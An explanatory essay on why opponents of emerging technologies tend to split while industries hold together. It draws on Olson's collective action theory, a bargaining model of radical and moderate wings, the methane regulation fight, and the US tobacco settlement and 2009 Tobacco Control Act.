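# Why opponents of emerging technologies split while proponents hold together, and when they do not

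## What the claim says and why groups hold together or split

Political fights over a new technology or a harmful product usually have two sides. Opponents want a ban, a delay or stricter rules. Many do not object to the technology itself. Parents who want age limits on social media count as opponents, as does an engineer who wants tougher licensing for reactors. Proponents are the firms, investors, officials and allied groups that want to develop or sell the technology or product with few restrictions. Tobacco, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, social media and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have all produced such fights.

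Observers often say that opponents of an emerging technology quarrel over what to ask for while its proponents defend a single position. This claim holds for a given dispute if opponents publicly back conflicting demands, bills or tactics (fragmentation) while, over the same period, proponents publicly back one position even where their interests differ (cohesion). Evidence that opponents split is therefore only half of the evidence required. A dispute counts against the claim if both sides split or if only the proponents do. Whether a split changes the eventual law is a separate question that only studies of many campaigns can answer.

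People with a common interest can fail to organise, organise in many separate bodies, or form bodies that back conflicting demands. Only the third is fragmentation, and two organisations are enough for it if one lobbies for a bill and the other lobbies against it. Consumers mostly fail to organise. The economist Mancur Olson observed in *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry, that in no major country do most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers. Separate bodies can still make the same demand. In August 2019, for example, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion in assets jointly asked US oil and gas companies to support federal methane rules, as Drahos recounts in *Breaking ranks* (2025).

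The distinction matters because the best-known theory in the field explains why people fail to organise, and it is easily misapplied to why organised people fall out.

### Olson on who pays for a common good

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even when they would all be better off if they did. Many social scientists before him had assumed that they would, much as one person acts on a private interest. A lobbying victory is a common good because the people who contributed to the campaign cannot exclude those who didn't from its benefits. Each person therefore has a reason to free ride, that is, to enjoy the result without contributing to it.

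Olson gives a rule for when somebody pays anyway. If a campaign costs C and brings the group a total gain of V, a member whose share of the gain is F receives F × V. If F × V is larger than C, that member comes out ahead even after paying the entire cost, and Olson presumes that the campaign will happen. Equivalently, the member's share must be larger than the ratio of the cost to the total gain, or F > C/V.

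In a hypothetical case, a campaign costs $10 million. Five firms would each gain $40 million from winning one, and ten million people would each gain $50 from winning their own.

| | Five firms | Ten million people |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to each member | $40 million | $50 |
| Total gain (V) | $200 million | $500 million |
| Cost of the campaign (C) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each member's share (F) | 1/5 | 1/10,000,000 |
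| Share needed to pay alone (C/V) | 1/20 | 1/50 |
| Would any member pay alone? | Yes, any of the five | No |

The people have two and a half times as much at stake as the firms. If each person gave a dollar, they could pay for the campaign and get $50 each in return. But one person's dollar has no visible effect on whether the campaign goes ahead, and those who don't contribute also get the $50 if it succeeds, so people keep their dollars.

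Olson called a group like the five firms "privileged" and a group like the ten million "latent". Between them he put intermediate groups, in which nobody would pay alone but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing. Such groups may or may not act together. A privileged group may also fail to act, because a firm that pays for everything nets $30 million while a firm that lets another pay nets $40 million, so each has a reason to wait. Olson conceded in a footnote that all of them might hold out, though he doubted they would do so permanently.

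Unequal stakes make it more likely that someone will pay. Suppose one firm stood to gain $168 million and the other four $8 million each. Only the big firm could profit from paying alone, everyone would know it, and it would probably pay. Olson described a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small". He also thought small groups would usually spend too little, because the member who pays gets only part of the benefit and stops when spending more would cost it more than it gains.

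Olson argued that whether rival firms can be treated as a group depends on what they are after. In the market, one firm's sale is another firm's lost sale, so each would like the rest to disappear. When the same firms want a lower tax or a tariff, one firm's benefit takes nothing from the others, so they welcome every ally. They have a common reason to fight a rule that burdens them all equally, but they become rivals again when a rule would move customers from some firms to others.

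Large groups sometimes organise, and Olson explained the durable cases mainly by selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors face. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations have deducted their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, referrals and insurance. People join for these reasons, and the lobbying is a by-product. In the later dictionary entry, Olson added that established groups have more of these incentives available than outsiders do. Unemployed people, for example, cannot make membership of their organisation a condition of employment.

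*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) identifies a weak point in the argument about size. Olson's conclusion holds if a common good costs more when more people share it, but the cost of lobbying mostly doesn't rise this way. Winning a tax loophole may take the same effort whether one company benefits or a thousand. When the cost is fixed, extra beneficiaries do no harm, and they make it more likely that at least one of them is both keen enough and rich enough to pay. If one person in a hundred is, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of containing such a person, a group of a hundred has about a 60% chance, and a group of a thousand is practically certain to contain one.

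Variation within a group can reduce the number of people who have to act. In another of their examples, the users of a computer centre want a $125 program and would give $5 each on average. If everyone gives $5, it takes 25 people to pay for it. If the amounts vary around that average, 20 generous people can pay for it in a group of 100, and 16 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more people who would give well over $5.

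The ten million people in the table fail to act partly because the table treats them as identical. If one of them had a stake, or a conviction, worth more than $10 million, the campaign would go ahead. An advocacy group that relies on a few committed donors is closer to this case than to Olson's latent group. A movement may also run into trouble later if the few patrons who got it started have different convictions, though Oliver and Marwell do not draw this conclusion.

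### Concentrated and diffuse interests

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used a related contrast in a table best known from *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). The table sorts policies by whether few or many people bear the costs, and whether few or many enjoy the benefits. Each combination tends to produce a different kind of politics.

| | A few enjoy the benefits | Many share the benefits |
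|---|---|---|
| **A few bear the costs** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other, for instance over a rule that moves business from one industry to another | Entrepreneurial politics: a few organised losers face a scattered public, for instance over a safety rule for one industry |
| **Many share the costs** | Client politics: a small group wins favours that hardly anyone notices paying for, such as a tariff | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion and parties decide, for instance over a general pension paid from broad taxes |

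Restrictions on a new technology usually fall under entrepreneurial politics, because a few firms would bear the cost while a large public would be slightly safer. The name refers to the politician or campaigner needed to get the public to care for long enough to pass a law. But the same technology can fall into a different category when other groups also have a concentrated interest, such as the neighbours of a proposed reactor or small firms facing a rule that only large firms can afford. There are then organised interests on both sides.

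Trumbull (2012) argued in *Strength in Numbers* that diffuse interests win quite often, though Olson's arithmetic and Wilson's table might suggest that they mostly lose. He drew on cases in several countries, including farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States. In his view, the hard part of influencing policy is legitimation rather than organisation, since a group has to persuade legislators that its aim deserves more respect than the industry's. Groups do this through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, unlikely alliances of activists, regulators and parts of industry around a story about a wider public benefit, such as protection from harm.

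David Bollier's *The logic of collective action* (Resilience, 2013) quotes a fuller summary of Trumbull's reasons by Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution. People trust diffuse groups more because such groups look less self-interested. Ideology, like money, gets people to act. Officials sometimes take up a cause before anyone has organised for it. Franklin Roosevelt's government, for example, started a federal pension before retired people thought of themselves as a political group. Diffuse interests can also ally with concentrated ones, as when consumers join exporters in opposing trade barriers.

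Michael Munger (2013), in a review of Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers*, agreed that diffuse interests win more often than a naive model would predict, but thought Trumbull had caricatured Olson. According to Munger, Olson never denied that effective large groups form. Olson wanted to explain how so many do when the economics alone predicts failure, and he looked to selective incentives, ideology and social ties. Munger also complained that Trumbull had confused Olson's argument with the Chicago theory of regulatory capture, a separate argument about how industries come to control their regulators.

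Munger is probably right about what Olson meant, although some of Olson's own sentences encourage the caricature. Trumbull is still right that being hard to organise is a poor guide to who loses. The coalitions he describes bring together activists, officials and firms who want the same law for different reasons, so an opponent can try to split them by satisfying one partner without the others. The firms in these coalitions have also already left their own side.

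None of this explains why organised groups fall out with each other. Olson stated explicitly that his conclusions about free-riding hold even when a group agrees unanimously about the common good and how to get it. A movement could therefore get every member to contribute and still split over what to demand.

### Why organised groups split

Proponents who like things as they are only have to oppose new rules. Firms among them may differ in how much they would lose from a rule, but as long as each would lose something, they can all take the same position without drafting a proposal. Opponents have to choose something to replace the status quo, such as a ban, a strict law, a warning label or a delay. Even if they all prefer any of these to nothing, there may be no option that a majority of them will stick to.

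Imagine three groups of equal weight. The first ranks a ban above a strict law and a strict law above a label. The second prefers the strict law, then the label, and puts the ban last because it thinks a ban excessive. The third wants a label and would take a ban next. It puts the strict law last, because it fears that an official licence would make the product respectable. Two groups out of three prefer the ban to the strict law, two prefer the strict law to the label, and two prefer the label to the ban. Whatever the movement adopts, two-thirds of it can name something they would rather have. (The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785.)

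Differences like these need not break up a coalition, a set of independent organisations that coordinate towards a shared aim. The advocacy coalition framework, an influential theory of such alliances, distinguishes deep beliefs about fundamental values, core beliefs about a policy field, and secondary beliefs about instruments. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 works that use the framework and stresses that shared beliefs, access to resources and trust help members coordinate. A dispute over labels and bans appears to be about instruments, so allies who agree about the danger and trust each other should be able to live with it, although this gets harder once somebody on the other side makes an offer.

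Suppose an opposing coalition has a moderate wing and a radical wing, which scholars of social movements call a radical flank. On a scale where having no law is worth 0, moderates value the full law at 8 and radicals value it at 10. If they stay united, the law has a 20% chance of passing. The industry then signals that it could accept a weak law. Moderates value the weak law at 6. Radicals value it at −1 because they expect it to make the issue seem less urgent and leave the product on sale. If the moderates accept, the weak law has a 90% chance of passing even if the radicals oppose it.

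The moderates accept the offer because 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is more than 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, while the radicals fight because 0.2 × 10 = 2 is more than 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. They split even though nobody is confused, vain or paid by the industry, and the moderates still think the full law is best. A partial concession is an offer of this kind, which satisfies some members of the other side and leaves the rest unsatisfied or worse off.

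On these numbers, the radicals couldn't compensate the moderates enough to make them stay, assuming the two wings' gains can be compared at all. Unity leaves the radicals 2.9 better off (from −0.9 to 2) and the moderates 3.8 worse off, so even if the radicals handed over their whole gain in donations, staff time or public credit, the moderates would still do better by leaving.

The prospect of further chances can change the moderates' minds. If the full law gets a new 20% chance every year, the probability that it passes at least once in five years is about 67%. For a moderate who doesn't mind waiting, holding out is then worth about 5.38, slightly less than the 5.4 on offer. With a sixth year it is worth 5.9, and the moderate should refuse the offer. Two groups with identical values can therefore split because only one of them expects the opportunity to return. In practice, the product also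 goes on doing harm while they wait, which makes holding out less attractive.

The industry must also gain from the offer. If the full law would cost it 20 and has a 20% chance of passing, the expected cost is 4. A weak law that costs 3 and has a 90% chance of passing has an expected cost of 2.7, so the industry does better by offering it. If the full law had only a 2% chance, its expected cost would be 0.4, and the industry would do better to offer nothing. Such concessions therefore go to opponents who have become a threat. A movement may look more divided just as it becomes stronger, and an observer who blames its weakness on its divisions can miss that its growing strength came first and led to them.

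This works equally well in the other direction. Suppose a regulator considers a harsh rule that would cost large firms 8 and small firms 10, with a 50% chance of passing if all the firms oppose it. The regulator then offers a different rule requiring equipment that the large firms have mostly installed already, so it would cost them 1 and the small firms 9. This rule has a 90% chance of passing if the large firms support it.

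| Member | If its side stays united | If the large or moderate members accept the offer | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate opponents | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | Accepts |
| Radical opponents | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 | Fights |
| Large firms | 0.5 × −8 = −4 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 | Accepts |
| Small firms | 0.5 × −10 = −5 | 0.9 × −9 = −8.1 | Fights |

A large firm that accepts such an offer breaks ranks, meaning that it publicly departs from its own side's position, as the cigarette maker Philip Morris did when it supported federal regulation of tobacco. The arithmetic gives no reason to think this is less likely than a split among campaigners. If opponents do divide more often than proponents, the reason must be something else, perhaps how often each side receives such offers or what a member loses by leaving.

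### What it costs a firm to break ranks

Evidence on what firms lose by leaving is scarce, since they seldom explain in public why they kept quiet. Drahos collected some in 71 confidential interviews between 2022 and 2024, including 13 with senior people at US oil and gas companies and 15 with people at trade associations. He also read internal documents that a congressional inquiry had released. He studied a federal rule on leaks of methane, a greenhouse gas, from oil and gas facilities. The Obama administration finalised the rule in 2016, the Trump administration rescinded it and the Biden administration reinstated it. The case is unusually good because one can see firms change their positions on roughly the same rule.

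Under Obama the industry held together. Its trade associations and more than thirty companies publicly opposed the rule or argued for a weaker one, while the largest firms endorsed their associations or said nothing. Most of this opposition was sincere, because the rule cost money and obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to then regulate the much larger stock of existing wells and pipelines. Executives also worried that any sign of support would bring more regulation than they expected, a danger Drahos calls precipitation risk.

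A few companies, however, wanted federal regulation and would say so privately to officials or inside the associations, but none would say so in public, in large part because of their peers. The same companies have to work together on one political issue after another, and a firm that defects on methane may find that nobody listens to it on the next issue. Interviewees described chief executives lobbying one another and associations shutting dissenters out of their discussions. Others valued having an effective association; one executive recalled wanting "to be a team player".

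This exclusion is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because the penalty falls only on the firm that leaves. An alliance of campaign groups formed over a single bill may have much less to withhold from a member that leaves. That would be one reason to expect industries to hold together better, but Drahos did not study campaigners, so his interviews can't settle the comparison. They do show that a united public front can include firms that disagree with it, so an industry's public statements may not reflect its real preferences.

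The oil and gas industry, previously united, split over federal methane regulation under Trump. Twelve companies, beginning with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor, publicly supported regulation, while nearly all the trade associations backed deregulation. One executive told Drahos that the quarrel "almost broke up" the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main association.

For the firms that left, detecting and stopping leaks had become cheaper. Some had already cut their emissions, so a federal rule would require little more of them, and some disliked following a different rule in each state. Large firms had also come to see leaks anywhere in the industry as a threat to the reputation of natural gas, and a few firms acting voluntarily could do nothing about the worst offenders. Executives at other firms accused the majors of using regulation to put smaller competitors out of business,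 which people at the majors denied.

Investors pushed in the same direction. In late 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets supported a letter to companies about methane. By December 2018 a similar appeal had 61 signatories with $1.9 trillion, and the statement with 140 signatories followed eight months later. Some of those behind the campaign aimed to "pick off companies" and "split the industry", knowing that a divided industry would find it harder to resist. They concentrated on large, listed, visible firms. Small operators and firms owned by private equity felt little of this pressure and faced relatively higher costs, and most did not change their position. This is close to the split in the table above, with shareholders adding to the pressure from the regulator.

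The firms that left did suffer for it. One executive said that peers treated his company badly and that it lost influence. But the company had calculated that methane was a bigger danger to the industry than isolation was to itself.

The industry then reunited, this time in support of regulation. In 2021 the Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and needed only a simple majority to restore the rule, and the legal challenges to it were over. The American Petroleum Institute declared general support for federal methane regulation, as did other associations and four more companies. Drahos attributes much of this support to firms that still disliked the rule but wanted a say in its details. Losing hope of defeating the rule united the industry about as well as confidence had under Obama.

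### Blocking and building

The methane case supports only limited conclusions, because the companies mostly argued about whether there should be a federal rule, and much less about what it should contain. Drahos says he can't tell how strict a rule the supporters would have accepted. The companies were united against a rule in 2016 and united for one in 2021, but it is much easier to agree on the answer to a yes-or-no question than on the text of a law.

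That difference is the most promising candidate for an asymmetry between the two sides, because blocking a law takes less agreement than passing one. A bill in the US Congress normally has to get through a committee, pass two chambers and win the president's signature. If it had an 80% chance at each of those four stages, and the stages were independent, it would become law only about 41% of the time. Supporters have to agree on a single bill, but opponents can defeat it at any stage without agreeing on a reason. One firm can call the bill too expensive, another can call it premature, and a third can argue that the matter belongs to the states.

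Lindberg and Kammermann's work on energy transitions, as reported by Wesche and colleagues, fits this claim. It found that coalitions are fairly easy to identify in the early years, when people are for or against the change. Later the argument shifts to how ambitious the policy should be and how to design the market, and the coalitions become harder to tell apart.

A shared goal of blocking rules cannot fully explain why groups hold together, because the oil and gas industry split under Trump over whether to have a rule at all. Firms unite against a new rule only while all of them expect it to hurt them, and by 2019 some no longer expected that.

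Still, if the advantage comes from blocking, it belongs to whoever is defending the status quo, and that is not always the industry. When a company needs a permit to build, its opponents only have to oppose it. Residents who fear an accident can join ratepayers who fear higher bills without agreeing on what should be built instead. Firms also lose the advantage when they want a new law. A company that asks Congress for a national statute overriding state rules (preemption) has to say what the statute should contain, and its competitors may each want something different.

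## The US tobacco settlement and the law that followed, 1997 to 2009

In the spring of 1997, about forty states were suing the American cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies could settle those suits by private contract, but they also wanted to stop anyone else from suing, which required an act of Congress. The industry therefore had to help create a law after decades of blocking them.

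On 3 April 1997 the chief executives of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds met trial lawyers and state attorneys general in secret at a hotel in Crystal City, Virginia. One public health advocate joined them: Matthew Myers, general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, a fairly new organisation that also campaigned as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. He went without consulting the rest of the movement, and Shatenstein, in *Smoke in their eyes*, treats this as the original cause of the quarrel that followed.

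The negotiators announced a deal on 20 June. The industry would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), restrict its advertising and pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall by 60% within ten years. In return it would get protection in court. Senator Edward Kennedy later said, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record's *National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act* (1998), that the deal ruled out class actions, punitive damages, suits by health insurers and all future suits by governments, though smokers could still sue individually. By his account, it also gave parent companies immunity and capped what the industry could have to pay each year.

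The two halves of the bargain depended on each other. If Congress had imposed the advertising limits without the companies' consent, courts would probably have struck some of them down, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech. Companies can waive that protection, but they had no reason to do so without getting something in return.

### Two coalitions against one industry

The health groups split over whether to accept legal protections for the tobacco companies. Myers's organisation led ENACT (Effective National Action to Control Tobacco), a coalition of about 50 groups. ENACT had been willing to accept a ban on class actions in exchange for advertising curbs and multibillion-dollar payments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Smoking Groups Appear to Close Ranks* (1998). The rival coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco, had 200 national, state and local groups by January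 1998 and firmly opposed immunity.

The deal's critics were also split into two camps, according to a Washington Monthly review of a book on the affair. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, saw the settlement as an industry ploy. His camp wanted to bankrupt the companies and preferred state and local campaigns because it expected Washington to weaken any reform. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, thought Congress could pass a good law and kept pressing for a tougher one. Koop and Kessler might have accepted a better federal offer, but Glantz's camp would have seen little improvement in one.

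The dispute got personal. One group picketed the Center with leaflets that showed Myers's photograph and the words "WANTED FOR SELLING OUT THE PUBLIC'S HEALTH". Its members suggested that the Center expected to make millions from administering the settlement money, and the claim persisted even after the Center pledged to take none. An activist recalled that when the Center kept quiet about the talks, Glantz "filled the void". Allies who had agreed for decades about the danger of smoking stopped trusting each other within weeks. Some of that distrust was avoidable, but the disagreement about immunity would have come up however Myers had behaved.

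By early 1998 the two coalitions had moved closer together. McCain, who chaired the Senate committee handling the legislation, wrote to 34 groups in January asking for a common position. On 17 February twenty health organisations, including Myers's, signed a letter opposing immunity for "past, present or future misdeeds". The letter largely ended the internal split, according to press reports collected in California Healthline's *SETTLEMENT*.

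ENACT had changed its position more than the other side had. Myers explained that "two months ago or 12 months ago" his side would have judged differently what Congress could achieve, and that aiming too low would be a mistake. As in the earlier bargaining example, what moderates will accept depends on what they expect to get by waiting. The movement had thus reunited around the demand the industry was least willing to meet.

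### The McCain bill

John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, got his bill through the Senate Commerce Committee by 19 votes to 1 in early April 1998. It asked much more of the industry than the deal had. Payments rose to $516 billion over 25 years, and the penalties for missing youth smoking targets roughly doubled, according to the committee's report. In the version Senator John Kerry described on the floor, the industry would pay $80 million for each of the first five percentage points by which it missed a target, $160 million for each of the next five and $240 million for each point after that, so a 12-point miss would cost $1.68 billion.

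Most of the legal protection had disappeared. The bans on class actions and punitive damages were dropped just before the committee voted, and immunity for parent companies was dropped in later negotiations. The main protection left was an $8 billion limit on what the companies would have to pay out in any one year. They would still owe the rest, so if courts ordered them to pay $20 billion, they would pay it over three years instead of one. The limit would apply only to companies that agreed to the advertising restrictions and the youth penalties.

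The industry left the negotiations before it was clear whether the cap would survive. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1998), the chairman of RJR Nabisco, the parent company of RJ Reynolds, announced on 8 April that his firm was withdrawing and predicted that he and his fellow executives would kill the bill. The other companies withdrew too.

Six weeks later Senators Judd Gregg, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, moved to strip out the cap. Kerry argued that it was the bill's only incentive for the companies to cooperate, and that without it they would fight the advertising limits and youth penalties in court for years. He said the first plaintiffs to win could also bankrupt the companies and leave nothing for anyone else, as had happened with asbestos. Kennedy replied that Congress did not need the industry's consent to protect children, and that because the cap also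 covered future misconduct, it would weaken the main deterrent to it. He added that if the cap was as generous as its defenders claimed, the companies would never reach it and so did not need it.

Orrin Hatch, a Republican who wanted to go back to something like the 1997 deal, voted with Kerry but thought the cap too small to bring the companies back. Kerry admitted there was "no guarantee" they would sign. Senator Dick Durbin, by contrast, guessed in Media Awareness Project's *Anti-Smoking Bill Hits Snag In Senate*, a reposted news report, that a harsher bill might drive the companies back to negotiations, and that senators could restore a limit then.

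On 21 May the Senate voted 61 to 37 against setting aside the amendment to remove the cap (Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00145*, 1998). The count of 79 to 19 sometimes given for this vote belongs to an earlier, non-binding resolution against immunity (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*), on which Democrats opposed immunity by 42 to 2. In the May vote, Democrats, the party most sympathetic to the health groups, split over the cap as those groups had, with 20 voting to keep it and 24 to remove it.

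Among Republicans, 17 voted to keep the cap and 37 to remove it, and many of the 37 wanted no bill at all. Kerry called the alliance of the industry's friends and its fiercest critics "perverse". The margin overstates how many senators had firm views. California Healthline's *TOBACCO*, a digest of the next day's papers, reports that the vote looked close until the outcome was clear, and that several senators then switched so they could say they had voted against tobacco companies.

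Health groups drew opposite conclusions from the Senate vote. Claybrook (1998), in *Statement by Public Citizen President Joan Claybrook on the Senate Vote*, called it "a major victory for public health". Scott Ballin of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids warned that senators who had proved their toughness would feel safe killing the whole bill later.

Senate opponents blocked the tobacco bill on 17 June 1998. Supporters needed 60 votes to end debate and got 57, with 42 against, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459* (1998). A second vote, on a budget rule, sent the bill back to committee, and it never came out.

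### Who killed it

Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who had worked on tobacco since the 1960s, blamed his own side for much of the bill's failure. In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), he acknowledged that the industry and its allies in Congress had undermined the bill, but he wrote that the "killing blows", a phrase quoted by Publishers Weekly, came from the leaders of the tobacco control movement. He knew everyone involved and used their emails, but he was also defending Myers, a friend, and he interviewed most of the main participants but not Glantz.

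The roll calls do not support him if he means the final votes. Only two Democrats voted against ending debate, as California Healthline noted, so 40 of the 42 votes against came from Republicans. Almost all the Democrats who had voted to remove the cap also voted to end debate and keep the bill alive, but most of the Republicans who had joined them did not. If 37 of the 55 Republican senators voted to remove the cap and 40 voted against ending debate, at least 22 did both. Ballin's warning was correct, but those senators would presumably have opposed the bill even with the cap in it.

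Their reasons for opposing it were partly electoral. According to Time magazine, Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, first helped the bill along because he feared voters would punish his party for blocking it. By June he had changed his mind. Senator Mitch McConnell of tobacco-growing Kentucky told him Republican candidates were safe, and that the industry had promised to run advertisements defending senators who killed the bill. President Clinton, preoccupied with the Lewinsky scandal, put little pressure on anyone.

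Republicans had also loaded the bill with amendments, including a tax cut for married couples and money for fighting illegal drugs. Lott told the bill's supporters that these would help it pass. ENACT complained in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *ENACT Coalition Calls On Congress To Push For Restoration Of Public Health* (1998) that the amendments used up nearly all the money meant for reducing smoking, but it continued to support the bill. Opponents then cited the bill's size as a reason to vote it down.

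Five companies, including Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds, paid for a campaign that presented the bill as a huge tax increase. Time put the cost at $40 million, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* put it at $50 million, five times what the insurance industry had spent on its advertisements against Clinton's health plan. McCain heard callers to talk shows repeating the slogans. A survey partly funded by the industry found voters against the bill by 57% to 34%. A week later an ENACT survey, announced in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Poll* (1998), found strong support for the bill and reported that the public was twice as likely to vote for its supporters in November. The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the difference. The advertisements may have had less effect on voters' opinions than on nervous senators, who gained some confidence that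 voters would not punish them for opposing the bill.

These causes fit a simple account in which a rich industry and a friendly party defeated a popular bill, but they are linked to the causes Pertschuk gives. If the industry had still supported the bill in June, it would not have bought the advertisements or promised to protect senators who voted no, and three more Republican votes would have been enough to end debate. The main question is therefore why the industry withdrew its support, and Pertschuk has a better case there. It withdrew when the price had risen by about 40% and it had lost most of its legal protection, and health advocates had been demanding both changes.

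Others also contributed to the failure of the 1997 settlement. A Minnesota lawsuit had produced damaging internal documents, which strengthened everyone who wanted tougher terms. Clinton did not endorse the deal in the summer of 1997, and then planned $65.5 billion of education and health spending around tobacco revenue. Mike Moore, the Mississippi attorney general who started the state lawsuits, blamed "partisan politics and overreaching ... by everybody".

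By February 1998 the groups had agreed to oppose immunity, so division did not cause the overreaching, if it was that. Their split may have done more damage in the second half of 1997, when the industry still backed the deal and a united movement could have pressed Clinton to send it to Congress. Pertschuk's verdict is plausible for those months, but it is hard to be more certain because Congress might have rejected the 1997 terms too.

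The tobacco industry was divided before the talks. In March 1997 Liggett, a small cigarette maker, broke with the other companies, settled with 22 states and handed over internal documents. The industry found it easier to unite after April 1998, when it was again trying to block legislation, because the large firms had only to agree that the McCain bill was worse than no bill.

### Whether no deal was better

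After the defeat, advocates still disagreed about whether the final version should have passed, and some denied that its failure was a loss. Myers and Richard Daynard, a law professor who promoted lawsuits against the industry, discussed the question in Democracy Now!'s *Tobacco Industry Continues to Thrive*.

In February, Koop, Kessler and the editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had set out the case for refusing, calling for tobacco legislation with "no deals and no trades". They argued that Congress should pass a measure if it was good for public health, and that if the industry had to be bribed to accept it, something was wrong with the bargain. They also argued that no other industry enjoyed such protection. Hatch showed that this was wrong, since the Price-Anderson Act, for one, limited damages against nuclear operators.

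Another, practical argument against immunity was that the right to sue was worth more than its record suggested, because earlier juries had not seen the companies' own files. In 1998 no smoker had ever collected money from a jury verdict, so immunity seemed a small concession to those who wanted to trade it.

Later events support this side on at least one point. In 2006, in a case brought by the US government, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had violated the racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2009. If Kennedy described the 1997 terms correctly, they would have barred that case.

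In November 1998, without waiting for Congress, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest tobacco companies. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, an analysis of Philip Morris documents, gives the sum as $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled separately, so the totals in the table are not quite comparable.

| | June 1997 deal | McCain bill, as defeated | Master Settlement, 1998 |
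|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | about $516 billion | $206 billion |
| FDA authority over tobacco | Yes | Yes, stronger | No |
| Penalties if youth smoking stayed high | Yes | Yes, roughly doubled | No |
| Limits on private lawsuits | Severe | None after 21 May | None |
| Needed an act of Congress | Yes | Yes | No |

The states gave up their own claims, and the companies accepted some advertising restrictions, including an end to billboards. Most states spent the money on other things, and Washington Monthly's reviewer gave potholes as an example. Those who wanted to preserve private lawsuits got everything they asked for, but there was no FDA regulation for another eleven years. *End of 2023 Message from ASH Executive Director Laurent Huber* (Huber, 2023) reports that smoking still fell from 24.1% of Americans to 11.5% in the 25 years after the settlement. The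 argument has never been settled because nobody can say how much faster smoking might have fallen under the McCain bill.

### What Philip Morris planned

In 1995 Philip Morris began Project Sunrise, a long-term plan to restore its reputation and keep smoking socially acceptable. The project's documents became public through the lawsuits. One from 1996 attributes the strength of anti-smoking groups to their funding, their credibility and "their unity", and proposes to attack all three. *Project Sunrise*, a page on the industry-monitoring website TobaccoTactics, quotes the document's instruction to "drive a wedge between various anti groups".

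Joshua Slavitt, a policy director at Philip Morris, worked out the method. The company would research the groups, rank them from moderate to extreme, and offer to work with the moderates, preferably on laws against selling cigarettes to minors. It could advertise the partnership if a group accepted, or ask whether the group's real aim was prohibition if it refused. Either way, the groups would spend time arguing with each other.

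Some of this happened. Consultants compiled a database of organisations and their leaders. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, a large youth organisation, accepted money for an anti-smoking programme, but many of its state and local clubs then rejected it under pressure from tobacco control groups. An approach to health charities in Ohio failed, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a major funder of tobacco control, refused to meet. In the company's own polls, the share of Americans who viewed it favourably rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% a year later, but the company was also spending heavily on its image at the time.

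The documents prove that one company wanted to divide its opponents and thought that offers to moderates would do it, but they don't prove that the plan caused the split of 1997. Slavitt's colleagues expected to divide the movement over youth smoking versus prohibition. It divided over lawsuits instead, after talks that the whole industry had joined and that Myers chose to attend. People on both sides of the split had their own reasons for their positions. The later record is also thin, since executives knew from 1998 that outsiders would read what they wrote, and references to the project stop in 2000. Some of the plans, such as a series of newspaper articles about extremists, seem to have produced almost nothing.

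But the plan had a side effect on the industry, because a company that wants to look more responsible than its competitors has to differ from them in public.

### The 2009 Act

In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco, which invalidated the agency's 1996 rules on marketing to young people. Health groups now needed a law granting that authority, and Philip Morris wanted one too. In 2003 the company reportedly negotiated terms with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. It was the only tobacco company to support the resulting bill, which failed in a House-Senate conference.

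A similar bill, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, became law in June 2009. It passed the Senate by 79 to 17 and the House by 307 to 97, according to *Call to Action*, an article about the global tobacco treaty. RJ Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and that August they and several smaller firms sued to overturn parts of it. Philip Morris did not join them. Critics called the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after Philip Morris's main brand. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for competitors to take customers from the market leader, so the law would hurt Philip Morris less than its rivals.

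The split in the tobacco industry does not by itself explain why the bill passed in 2009. The bill failed in 1998, when the industry was united, but it also failed in 2004, when the industry was already split. By 2009 Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, which was friendlier to the bill than in 2004, and it passed by a wide margin. Philip Morris's support probably helped, since it gave senators from both parties some political cover.

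In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) separated what public health advocates had won in the law from what they had conceded.

| Subject | Gain | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| Product standards | The FDA can require lower nicotine and fewer harmful ingredients | It cannot require zero nicotine or ban cigarettes |
| New products | Makers need approval before selling them | Products on the market by 15 February 2007 are exempt |
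| Flavours | Congress banned strawberry, chocolate and many others | It left out menthol |
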